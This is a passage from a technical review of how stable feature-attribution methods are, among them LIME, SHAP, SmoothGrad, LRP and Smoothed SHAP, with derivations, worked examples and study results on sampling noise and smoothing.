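- integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image and multiplies by the difference from that image;
- DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a reference image.

For all three, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average. An input image for such a network has about 50,000 pixels, so two random selections of 1,000 would share about 2%. The maps therefore kept some of their content. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random noise did not substantially alter the maps' overall shape.

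Deliberate alterations to the images changed the maps far more than random noise did. Within the same limit of 8 levels, Ghorbani and colleagues searched for alterations that would lower the scores of the top pixels or shift the map's centre of mass, and kept only images with the same predicted label. A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero between its kinks, so the search had no gradient to follow. They therefore replaced the ReLUs with smooth approximations while searching, and the images they found also disrupted the original network's maps. In one photograph of a truck, the alterations moved the highlighted region to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

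Accidental changes to an image resemble the random noise more than the deliberate attack, so the 30% figure better reflects what an ordinary user would see. In both cases, Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability to the network, not the explainers.

### Separating noise from the effect of the input

LIME and sampled SHAP draw random samples, so studies of them need a further check before attributing instability to the model. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023) sort stability studies by whether the researcher changes the input, the model, or the explainer's settings, which they take to include the random seed. A study that explains two neighbouring inputs with fresh random draws for each changes both the input and the seed.

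A simple identity separates the two effects. Let $\phi(x, s)$ be the attribution for input $x$ when the explainer uses random draws $s$. For a neighbour $y$ and new draws $t$,

$$\phi(y,t) - \phi(x,s) = \bigl[\phi(y,t) - \phi(x,t)\bigr] + \bigl[\phi(x,t) - \phi(x,s)\bigr].$$

The last bracketed term is explainer noise, which anyone can measure by explaining the same input twice with different random draws. The term before it is the effect of changing the input while keeping the random draws fixed.

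Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe no step that fixes the random draws, and their estimate magnifies noise at short distances. Suppose two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.002, and unlimited sampling would give the input and its neighbour the same attribution. Noise alone then produces a ratio of 0.02 when the neighbour is 0.1 away and a ratio of 2 when it is 0.001 away. A search for the largest ratio will tend to favour very close neighbours, where noise inflates the ratio most. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's figures for LIME and SHAP may therefore overstate the instability that comes from the model, by an amount nobody can calculate from the published results.

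Fixing the draws doesn't completely isolate the model's effect. LIME's default bins produce the same jumps in every run, so those jumps remain in the first bracket. A linear model is a useful control, because any jump that also appears with one comes from the explainer.

### What more samples can repair

Drawing more altered copies reduces LIME's noise, but a user needs to know how many are enough. To illustrate the noise, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times on the model's prediction for the same tumour, drawing 1,000 copies and selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently across the runs.

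LIME chose these features one at a time, taking whichever was most correlated with the part of the prediction that its formula did not yet explain. When two candidates are nearly tied, chance decides the winner. S-LIME checks, before accepting a winner, whether it would probably win again with new copies. If $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ are the correlations of the top two candidates, the check requires

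$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of copies, $\hat\sigma^2$ measures how much the difference varies from copy to copy, and $Z_\alpha$ depends on how much risk of a reversal the user accepts. The 2 is there because both the original run and the imagined repeat vary. If the check fails, S-LIME draws more copies and starts again. The required gap shrinks with the square root of $n$, so if the observed gap is half of what the check requires, S-LIME needs about four times as many copies.

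On the tumour data, two ordinary LIME runs had the same top feature 61% of the time, and two S-LIME runs always did. For longer lists, Zhou and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. For the top five features, the index was 0.59 with LIME and 0.85 with S-LIME. In a harder test, they explained a network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, or 600 inputs in all. For two patients, the index for the top five rose from 0.26 to 1 and from 0.18 to 0.78, with up to 100,000 copies per explanation instead of 1,000. S-LIME needs an upper limit on the number of copies because if two features have exactly equal effects, adding more copies can't establish which should rank higher.

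Narrow kernels make the noise harder to remove. *GLIME* (2023) proves an upper bound on the number of copies LIME needs to converge, and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves a similar bound for image patches. The first bound grows exponentially with the number of features, and the second grows with the seventh power of the number of patches. Both also contain the factor $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. This factor is 55 when $\sigma = 1$ and nearly nine million when $\sigma = 0.5$. Far fewer copies may be enough in practice, but the results suggest that the most local explanations are the hardest to reproduce.

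Explanations of two nearby inputs can differ even when each converges as the number of perturbed copies grows. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that C-LIME, a variant for continuous features, also converges in this way. For example, suppose a fit of this kind approximates the rippled function $x + 0.05\sin(100x)$ with a straight line, using copies drawn around the input with a standard deviation of 0.001. The slope converges to about 5.98 at $x = 0$ and about $-3.98$ at $x = 0.0314$. Adding copies makes each estimate more certain but does not remove the difference between them. Zhou and colleagues state that S-LIME addresses sampling, but not the user's choice of settings or variability in the model itself.

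LIME with its default bins reacts to the same ripple quite differently. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with many copies and no penalty, a small change in a bounded model's outputs can only slightly change the explanation of a given input. If $\beta^f$ and $\beta^g$ are the lists of coefficients for models $f$ and $g$, then

$$\|\beta^f - \beta^g\| \le \frac{\sqrt{d(9d + 4p^2)}\;e^{1/(2\nu^2)}}{p-1}\,\|f-g\|_\infty,$$

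where $d$ is the number of features, $p$ the number of bins, $\nu$ the bandwidth, and $\|f-g\|_\infty$ the largest difference between the two models' outputs. With one feature and default settings, the multiplier is about 5.5. A ripple of height 0.05 can therefore move the coefficient by at most 0.28, whatever its frequency. In the rippled function it moves the coefficient by less than 0.01 if the copies spread evenly within each bin, because the ripple's peaks and troughs nearly cancel there.

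This guarantee compares two models at one input, so it doesn't limit how much the explanation changes when the input does. An applicant who crosses a bin edge can still get an attribution with the opposite sign. So for the rippled function, nearly all the instability comes from the model in the narrow fit and from the bins in default LIME.

Settings can also change an explanation even when the input and the random draws stay the same. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model at a central input, switching from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero. On a wine dataset, one coefficient changed sign as they varied the bandwidth.

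### Measurements from 2026

The 2017 and 2018 experiments used the networks and sampling budgets of their time, so their figures are poor estimates of how unstable explanations are today. Recent studies are more useful for identifying what causes the instability, particularly when they measure noise separately.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, a paper from August, measure only noise. They ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs per dataset, which gives every feature a distribution of scores instead of a single score. If the distributions of two features overlap, their order in any one run may be due to chance. The distance between distributions $p$ and $q$ is

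$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that all lie at least 0.9 apart by this measure. For two bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a distance of 0.9 means that the averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

Conti and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on four tabular datasets. With a random forest, SHAP's ranking was at least as stable as LIME's for every input in two datasets, and for 74% and 96% of inputs in the other two. On the first two, repeated SHAP runs gave practically identical values. Conti and colleagues point out, though, that an explainer that always returned the same arbitrary list of distinct numbers would get a perfect stability score. The gradient of a model whose slopes reverse between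 neighbouring inputs would too, provided its entries at each input were distinct.

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (June 2026) does change the input, and uses max-sensitivity to measure how much the explanation changes in response. It introduces Reveal-IG, an explainer that gradually moves each feature from its range of values in the data to its actual value. On tabular data, Reveal-IG was substantially more stable than explainers that perturb the input, although it didn't win every test of whether the highlighted features mattered to the model. Expected Gradients, which averages gradients over many reference points, could be highly sensitive even when it did reasonably well on those tests. How much of a model's instability appears in the explanation evidently depends a lot on the explainer.

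Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, made both measurements in one experiment. He trained a random forest to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars and then left it unchanged. He used LIME to explain the predictions for 120 people before and after replacing each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, using the same random draws both times. To measure noise, he explained the original inputs again with different draws. He turned off LIME's own bins, which would otherwise have confused the result.

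The table gives the median change in the age attribution, divided by the median noise of the same explainer. A value above 1 means that changing the age had more effect than rerunning the explainer.

| Age bands | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
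| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 |

For SHAP, the change always exceeded the noise. For LIME, it clearly exceeded the noise with three bands of equal width and barely did with three bands of equal numbers. In the other cases, comparing two separate LIME runs would not have distinguished the effect of the new age from chance. The effect was detectable only because the runs shared the same random draws.

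A high ratio can correspond to a small change, because SHAP's noise was so low. With ten bands of equal width, no one's age moved by more than about four years, and SHAP's age attribution changed by 0.0012, or about a tenth of a percentage point of predicted probability. With three such bands, the attribution changed by about two percentage points. The ranking of features hardly changed, and in every condition the median person kept the same top three features.

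The inputs in this experiment also differ more than the nearly identical pairs in the earlier studies. With three age bands, ages changed by more than six years on average. Patel proves that, for Kernel SHAP, the procedure amounts to changing the ages in the reference data as well as the person's own age, so some of the change in the attributions may come from the new reference data.

Patel's results give some indication of how much of the instability the model causes. SHAP's age attribution tended to change more for people whose predicted probability changed more, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.76 across the six conditions. For LIME, the correlation was about 0.1. Shapley values have to add up to the prediction minus a constant, so their sum must change whenever the prediction changes and the constant doesn't change by the same amount. In LIME, the intercept of the formula can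 change instead. But the predictions changed little. With three bands of equal width, 94% of people both kept the same predicted class and had a change in SHAP's age attribution larger than 95% of the changes that noise produced.

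## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input

The slope of the rippled function $x + 0.05\sin(100x)$ swings between $-4$ and 6, but its average over any stretch much longer than one ripple is close to 1. Someone who wants to know how the feature works around an input, and not only at one exact point, can therefore average the gradient over nearby inputs. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, does so with random noise:

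1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature of the input.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's output at this noisy copy.
3. Repeat for $n$ copies, each with new noise, and average the $n$ gradients.

In symbols,

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input doesn't change the model. The same averaging also works with other explanation methods, and Smilkov and colleagues used it with integrated gradients.

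Smilkov et al. tested SmoothGrad on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For Inception, noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values seemed to give the best balance between a clean map and one that keeps the image's structure, though the best level varied from image to image. Averaging more than 50 copies made little visible difference. After looking through 200 randomly chosen images, they judged that SmoothGrad kept the highlights on the object more consistently than plain or integrated gradients, especially when the background was uniform.

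These are judgements by eye. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct map to compare with, and they describe their evaluation as qualitative. How a map looks also depends on how it is drawn. For photographs they displayed absolute values, and they recommend capping the highest 1% of values, because a few outliers can otherwise turn the rest of the map black. They did not measure whether averaging makes the maps of two neighbouring inputs more similar, which is better judged from the mathematics.

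### Why the average is steadier

Let $f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)]$ be the model's average output over noisy copies of $x$. Its graph is a blurred version of the model's. If $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, the ratios of output change to input change are bounded, and as the step shrinks they approach the slope at almost every copy. Their average therefore approaches the average slope, which gives

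$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\bigr].$$

With unlimited copies, SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of the blurred model, as Sarpong and Commey also point out. The argument holds for functions with kinks, so it covers ReLU networks.

The blurred model's gradient can't change abruptly. Write $p$ for the density of the noise. For two inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla f_\sigma(y) = \int \nabla f(t)\,\bigl[p(t-x) - p(t-y)\bigr]\,dt.$$

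When $x$ and $y$ are close, the two bell curves nearly coincide, and only the area between them contributes. That area is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\|x-y\|/\sigma$, and no gradient is longer than $L$, so

$$\|\nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla f_\sigma(y)\| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{L}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\| \approx 0.8\,\frac{L}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

The averaged gradient therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant even for a ReLU network, and this limit doesn't depend on the number of features.

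The function $|x|$ shows that the constant can't be improved. Its averaged slope rises continuously from $-1$ to 1, with a maximum rate of $0.8/\sigma$. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, by Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, states a similar theorem with the smaller constant $L/(2\sigma)$, which this example rules out. The proof equates the area between two densities with their total variation distance, which is half that area.

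Averaging $\cos(kx)$ over Gaussian noise multiplies it by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, so the averaged slope of the rippled function is exactly $1 + 5e^{-5000\sigma^2}\cos(100x)$.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Ripple left in the slope | Range of averaged slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −4 to 6 |
| 0.01 | 3.03 | −2.03 to 4.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.32 to 1.68 |
| 0.03 | 0.056 | 0.944 to 1.056 |

With $\sigma = 0.03$, the inputs 0 and 0.0314 get attributions of 1.056 and 0.944 instead of 6 and $-4$. The attribution changes by at most 5.6 per unit of $x$, down from 500 without smoothing. The general bound is looser, at 160, because it holds for every function with the same $L$.

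### How wide the noise should be

More noise always lowers the bound, but it also blurs variation that a reader may care about. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe this trade-off in terms of frequency. Taking the gradient multiplies a wave of frequency $k$ by $k$, and averaging multiplies it by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, so the combined factor is $k\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. This factor is largest at $k = 1/\sigma$, so the explanation emphasises a band of frequencies that depends on the user's choice of $\sigma$.

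The choice of $\sigma$ can reverse the sign of an attribution. For example, $f(x) = -x + 0.1\sin(20x)$ is a falling line with a wave added. At $x = 0$, its averaged slope is $+0.67$ with $\sigma = 0.03$ and $-0.73$ with $\sigma = 0.1$. Both values are correct, the first for a neighbourhood of a few hundredths and the second for one of a few tenths. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that such contradictions can occur in a variant of SmoothGrad that squares each gradient before averaging, and they warn against adjusting $\sigma$ until the map looks right.

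They nevertheless prefer the squared variant, partly because positive and negative gradients can't cancel in it. But in the rippled function, cancellation removes the ripple. With $\sigma = 0.03$, the squared slopes average about 13.5. The trend contributes 1 and the ripple contributes the rest, and wider noise doesn't reduce the average. Averaging absolute values similarly gives about 3.2, although the trend's slope is 1. Sarpong and Commey note that an average of absolute gradients isn't the gradient of any smoothed model. For displaying absolute values, it is better to average first and drop the signs afterwards.

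Even moderate noise moves copies of an image far from the original. With 150,000 pixel values and noise of 10% of the range, a typical copy is about 39 pixel ranges away in straight-line distance, because the small changes add up. Noise also pushes some values outside the valid range. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied noise of 20% to 1,000 photographs. Every photograph had out-of-range values, which made up 12.6% of all pixel values. In one example, the map had mostly settled after 50 to 70 copies but was still somewhat grainy at 100, and they attribute the remaining grain to the out-of-range values.

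Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise width, narrow enough that the noisy value stays in range at least 95% of the time. But a pixel already at the edge of the range gets no noise, so the method doesn't smooth the model along that pixel's axis. The grain may also come from the smoothed model itself, which can still have fine detail.

### The error of a finite average

The error of an average over $n$ copies shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the rippled function, with $\sigma = 0.03$, the gradients of individual copies have a standard deviation of about 3.5. An average over 50 copies has a standard error of 0.5, nine times the ripple that remains in the exact average. If a user draws fresh noise for each input, the attributions at 0 and 0.0314 typically differ by about 0.7, although the exact averages differ by only 0.11. Reducing the standard error to 0.05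 takes about 5,000 copies.

Reusing the same noise for every input is a remedy that takes less computation, but it works only when the inputs are very close together. The averaged gradients at two inputs 0.001 apart then typically differ by about 0.05 instead of 0.7, because their errors are almost the same. At a distance of 0.0314, half the ripple's wavelength, reuse increases the typical difference to about 1, because fifty fixed shifts don't cancel the ripple completely and what is left of it has opposite signs at the two inputs. In a ReLU network, the average also still jumps whenever one of the copies crosses a kink, by one fiftieth of the change in slope there.

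The settings from 2017 are still in use. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, used 10% noise and 50 copies to clean up maps that show which parts of a training image influenced a later prediction. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 20 copies, with $\sigma = 0.1$. On the rippled function, 20 copies would give a standard error of 0.8. These settings may be adequate where the gradients vary less between copies, but a user can't know this without checking how much they vary.

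The check requires no extra gradient computations because it reuses the sampled gradients. VarGrad reports their variance instead of their mean, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as a way to highlight features whose gradient is locally unstable. For the rippled function, a reader would see from the standard deviation of 3.5, compared with an average of 1, that the slope varies a great deal nearby. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), which deals with weather forecasts, mentions two more variants: NoiseGrad, which adds the noise to the model's weights instead of the input, and FusionGrad, which adds it to both.

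### The same answer from a fitted line

Averaged gradients also have a close relative among the methods that only query the model's outputs. C-LIME, the variant of LIME for continuous features, draws Gaussian copies of the input just as SmoothGrad does. It then fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, with equal weight on every copy and no penalty. With unlimited copies, least squares gives feature $i$ the coefficient $\mathrm{cov}(f(x+\varepsilon), \varepsilon_i)/\sigma^2$. For a single feature, integration by parts shows that this is the averaged gradient:

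$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x+\varepsilon)] = \int f'(t)\,p(t-x)\,dt = \int f(t)\,\frac{t-x}{\sigma^2}\,p(t-x)\,dt = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(f(x+\varepsilon), \varepsilon)}{\sigma^2}.$$

Agarwal and colleagues prove the equivalence for any number of features. It means that the stability bound for SmoothGrad also holds for C-LIME.

They tested both methods on small neural networks trained on artificial data with two features, on 10,503 Polish companies at risk of bankruptcy and on 12,330 online shopping sessions. With $\sigma = 1$, the two explanations were close after about 100 copies. To measure stability, they drew ten neighbours of each test input, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and recorded the largest change in the explanation. The average of this change over the test inputs fell towards zero as the number of copies grew, and for SmoothGrad it levelled off at around 200 copies.

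This confirms the theory under easy conditions. Agarwal and colleagues had scaled the features of the two real datasets to a standard deviation of 1, so the noise was as wide as the spread of the data and ten times the typical distance between neighbours in each feature. The noisy copies of two neighbouring inputs therefore largely overlapped. The plots also leave out the plain gradient, so they don't show how much of the stability came from averaging and how much from the network already being smooth.

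SmoothGrad needed fewer copies than C-LIME in these tests, but C-LIME needs fewer when the function has a fast ripple. With 50 copies and $\sigma = 0.03$, the slope of a line fitted to the rippled function has a standard error of about 0.17, a third of SmoothGrad's. The error is smaller because the fit uses outputs, where the ripple is only 0.05 high, while SmoothGrad uses slopes, where it is 5 high. For a single wave and many copies, SmoothGrad has the larger error, averaged over positions along the wave, once $k\sigma$ exceeds about 1.4, which is also when there is most to gain from smoothing. However, fitting a line requires more copies than there are features, so it won't work for a photograph with 150,000 pixel values and a budget of 50 copies.

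### Models that jump

The equivalence fails when the model's output jumps. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve) for incomes of at least 50,000 dollars and 0 (reject) for lower incomes. A noisy copy almost never lands exactly on the cut-off, so every sampled gradient is zero and SmoothGrad returns zero, however many copies the user draws.

The blurred model, by contrast, has a clear slope. With noise of 1,000 dollars, the average output is 0.16 for an applicant earning 49,000 dollars, 0.50 at 50,000 and 0.84 at 51,000. At the cut-off, this average rises by 0.0004 per extra dollar. C-LIME finds this slope because it uses the model's outputs.

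A tree ensemble's output changes only in such jumps, so averaging its gradients is uninformative. In a model with both slopes and jumps, SmoothGrad captures only the slopes, and its result doesn't show that the jumps are missing.

Agarwal and colleagues state their equivalence for any function, and the lemma behind it requires only that derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. A step function meets that condition, but the integration by parts fails at the jump. Sarpong and Commey limit how fast the gradient may grow, but their condition also allows jumps if it applies only where the gradient exists. The Lipschitz condition used above excludes jumps, so the integration by parts holds.

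### The objection about higher derivatives

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, dispute that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient at all. They expand the sampled gradients in a Taylor series around the input and average over the noise. For a single feature, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x+\varepsilon)] = f'(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}f'''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}f^{(5)}(x) + \cdots$$

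The series begins with the plain gradient, followed by higher derivatives. Seo and colleagues find no term in it that corresponds to smoothing and conclude that SmoothGrad instead adds information about higher derivatives. A 2024 technical review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, repeats their conclusion.

The expansion is correct for functions that are smooth enough, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the series as a whole is the smoothing. In the rippled function with $\sigma = 0.03$, the ripple's contributions to the series at $x = 0$ are

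$$5 - 22.5 + 50.6 - 75.9 + 85.4 - \cdots = 0.056.$$

The higher derivatives cancel the ripple almost completely, and the sum equals the value from direct averaging. Seo and colleagues are right that the result can be far from the gradient at the input, so a user shouldn't read it as the slope at that point.

The series is also of little use for ReLU networks, whose higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist. For $|x|$ at $x = 0.01$, every term after the first is zero, so the series gives a slope of 1. The true average with $\sigma = 0.03$ is 0.26, because many of the noisy copies fall below zero, where the slope is $-1$. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks lack the smoothness they assume, but justify the assumption by noting that networks can approximate smooth functions. The formula for the blurred model's gradient holds without this assumption.

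### Averaging relevance scores

Other explanations can also be averaged over noisy copies, and some may need fewer copies for the average to converge. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the network's score for a class and passes it back layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among its inputs according to each input's contribution, which is its activation times its weight. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) studies how quickly the average of LRP attributions converges.

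The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of copies, as it does for gradients, but the constant in front is different. This constant depends on how widely a single entry can vary. For gradients, the bound on this range grows with the size of the network's weights. In the version of LRP that passes relevance only through positive contributions, every entry lies between 0 and 1 regardless of the weights. The guarantee is still weak in practice because the entries add up to at most 1. With 150,000 pixel values, the average entry is below 0.00001, so an error that is small compared with 1 can still be far larger than that. When negative contributions count as well, the bound still doesn't depend on the weights, but it grows with depth. With one common setting, it reaches about 786,000 for a ten-layer network.

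Binder and colleagues also measured convergence on 1,000 photographs with three image networks. They averaged the maps over two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 noisy copies and computed the distance between the two averages. For a ResNet-50 with 50 copies, the distance was 546 times as large for squared gradients as for the positive-only version of LRP, mostly because the two kinds of map have entries of very different sizes. After they rescaled every averaged map to the same length, the ratio was 2.6 for the positive-only version and 1.1 for the version that includes negative contributions. With 25 copies, the latter version no longer had an advantage on this network. On the other two networks, the rescaled ratios for 50 copies were between 1.6 and 4.1, so averaged LRP tends to need fewer copies, but only by a modest factor.

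### Limiting the influence of each gradient

It is also possible to reduce noise without extra copies of the input. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, build on integrated gradients, with a black image as the reference. At each step along the line from that image to the input, their method divides the change in the model's output among the pixels. If $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$ at that step, its share is

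$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}.$$

Raising the temperature $\tau$ makes the shares depend less on the gradients. For two pixels with gradients 3 and 0, the shares are 95% and 5% when $\tau = 3$, but 57% and 43% when $\tau = 30$. A sudden spike in one gradient therefore changes the attribution less at a high temperature. Myana and colleagues split the effect of a small input change into a part that comes from the model's response and a part that comes from shifting shares. Their bound on the second part is inversely proportional to $\tau$, while their bound on the first doesn't depend on $\tau$. The proof assumes that the model's gradient is Lipschitz, so it doesn't apply to models with kinks.

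The shares are always positive, so the method can't show that two features work in opposite directions. For $f = 2x_1 - x_2$, integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ are $(2, -1)$. With $\tau = 3$, the new method gives about $(0.73, 0.27)$, so the second feature appears to raise the output when it actually lowers it.

Myana and colleagues compared their method with SmoothGrad at 10% noise and 50 copies, using 50 random neighbours for each of 100 photographs. On a ResNet-101, max-sensitivity was 0.000086 for their method and 0.139 for SmoothGrad, a ratio of about 1,600. But max-sensitivity is low for any map whose entries are all tiny. On a relative measure, which divides the change in the attribution by the attribution's size, the figures were 1.07 and 102, a ratio of 96. On ViT-Base, a vision transformer, the ratio fell from about 150 on max-sensitivity to 2.5 on the relative measure.

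Uniform maps score well even on the relative measure. As $\tau$ grows, every pixel's share approaches the same value, so the map becomes very stable but differentiates less between pixels. Myana and colleagues found that their measure of cleanness kept improving as they raised $\tau$, but that intermediate values gave the best agreement with object outlines and the best scores on tests of whether the highlighted pixels matter to the model. They chose $\tau = 3$ by experiment because the theorem doesn't give a best value.

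## Averaging Shapley values over neighbouring data points

SmoothGrad finds nothing to average in a tree ensemble, whose gradient is zero wherever it exists. Shapley values still carry information about such a model, but they jump at its cut-offs. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose averaging these values too, for cases where the black box is so unstable that its SHAP values become hard to interpret. Their method, Smoothed SHAP, averages over real data points near the input instead of artificial noisy copies:

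1. Compute the Shapley values of every point in a dataset.
2. Give each point a weight that falls with its distance from the input $x$.
3. For each feature, take the weighted average of the points' Shapley values.

With data points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and bandwidth $\sigma$, feature $j$ receives

$$\hat\phi_j^{\,\mathrm{smtd}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i} K(x_i, x)\,\hat\phi_j(x_i)}{\sum_{i} K(x_i, x)}, \qquad K(x_i, x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

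This is a Nadaraya–Watson average, which Nadaraya and Watson published separately in 1964 as a way to fit a curve to scattered points. The curve's height at any position is a weighted average of the points' heights, with closer points weighted more. Here the heights are the Shapley values of one feature. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues show that this average is a consistent estimate of the mean Shapley value in the neighbourhood of $x$, so it approaches that mean as the dataset grows. It can be far off when there are few points near $x$.

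Most of the computation goes into finding the Shapley values of the whole dataset. Tree ensembles are the easiest case, because the TreeSHAP algorithm computes their exact Shapley values in polynomial time, as Sarpong and Commey note. Once the values are stored, a new average takes only one pass through them, with no further queries to the model. The average does not require the model's output at $x$, and it includes a person's own Shapley value only if she is one of the data points.

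### Three neighbours and three bandwidths

Suppose an applicant's Shapley value for income is $-0.4$. The dataset contains two other applicants, at distances 0.5 and 1 from her, whose Shapley values for income are 0.3 and 0.5. Her own weight is always 1.

| Bandwidth σ | Weight at distance 0.5 | Weight at distance 1 | Smoothed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
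| 2 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

The sign changes at a bandwidth of about $\sigma = 0.96$. With $\sigma = 1$, positive and negative values cancel to give 0.01, so a reader would conclude that income hardly matters, although it matters a good deal for all three people.

Whether the dataset includes the applicant matters even more. Without her, the average at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 0.31 instead of $-0.20$, and it is positive at every bandwidth. Anyone who reports a smoothed value should therefore say whether it includes the input's own attribution.

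### What the smoothed values add up to

Each data point's Shapley values sum to its own prediction minus the average prediction. With normalised weights $w_i$, the smoothed values for $x$ therefore satisfy

$$\sum_j \hat\phi_j^{\,\mathrm{smtd}}(x) = \sum_i w_i f(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

The averaged Shapley values divide up the neighbours' average prediction, which can differ a lot from the prediction for the applicant when the model is unstable. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that Smoothed SHAP still satisfies the Shapley axioms. This is because it is the Shapley value of a different game, in which each coalition's payoff is an average over the neighbourhood.

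A point's SHAP total doesn't show whether its individual attributions are right. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) consider predicting a model's output at a new point from a distance-weighted average of the SHAP totals of nearby points. The attributions cancel out, leaving a weighted average of the model's own predictions. Fabricated attributions with the same totals would give the same result.

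### Neighbourhood SHAP

The same paper introduces a second method with a similar name and a different purpose. Neighbourhood SHAP doesn't average explanations. It explains the input $x$ itself but changes the reference distribution, so that replacement values for absent features come mostly from data points close to $x$. The payoff of a coalition $S$ becomes

$$v(S) \approx \frac{\sum_i K(x^*_{i,\bar S}, x_{\bar S})\, f(x_S, x^*_{i,\bar S})}{\sum_i K(x^*_{i,\bar S}, x_{\bar S})},$$

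where $x^*_{i,\bar S}$ holds the absent features' values from data point $i$. Ordinary SHAP compares an applicant with the whole population, and Neighbourhood SHAP compares her with people like her.

A model with one feature shows how differently the two methods treat instability. Let $\tilde f(x)$ be the weighted average prediction around $x$. If both methods use the same kernel and data, the ordinary Shapley value splits exactly in two:

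$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] = \underbrace{\tilde f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]}_{\text{Smoothed SHAP}} + \underbrace{f(x) - \tilde f(x)}_{\text{Neighbourhood SHAP}}.$$

For the rippled function $x + 0.05\sin(100x)$, with plenty of data spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.03$, Smoothed SHAP gives about $x - 0.5 + 0.005\sin(100x)$ away from the ends. This is the trend with a tenth of the ripple. Neighbourhood SHAP gives about $0.045\sin(100x)$, the rest of the ripple without the trend, so a reader troubled by the ripple would find it worse than ordinary SHAP. With several features, the total attributions from the two methods still add up to the ordinary SHAP total, but the two attributions for a single feature may not add up to its ordinary SHAP value.

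The bandwidth also has opposite effects on the two methods. As it grows, Neighbourhood SHAP approaches ordinary SHAP, while Smoothed SHAP approaches the average of the Shapley values across the dataset. As it shrinks to zero, Neighbourhood SHAP goes to zero, and Smoothed SHAP returns to the ordinary SHAP value if $x$ is in the dataset.

Neighbourhood SHAP can also reverse signs, but it does so because it changes the comparison group. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a bike-rental model's prediction for a hot period, with a temperature of 0.82 on a scale where the median is 0.50. Temperature had a positive Shapley value when the period was compared with the whole population and a negative one when it was compared with similar periods. Both signs are consistent with the data, in which the correlation between temperature and rentals is 0.47 overall but $-0.08$ within 0.05 of this temperature.

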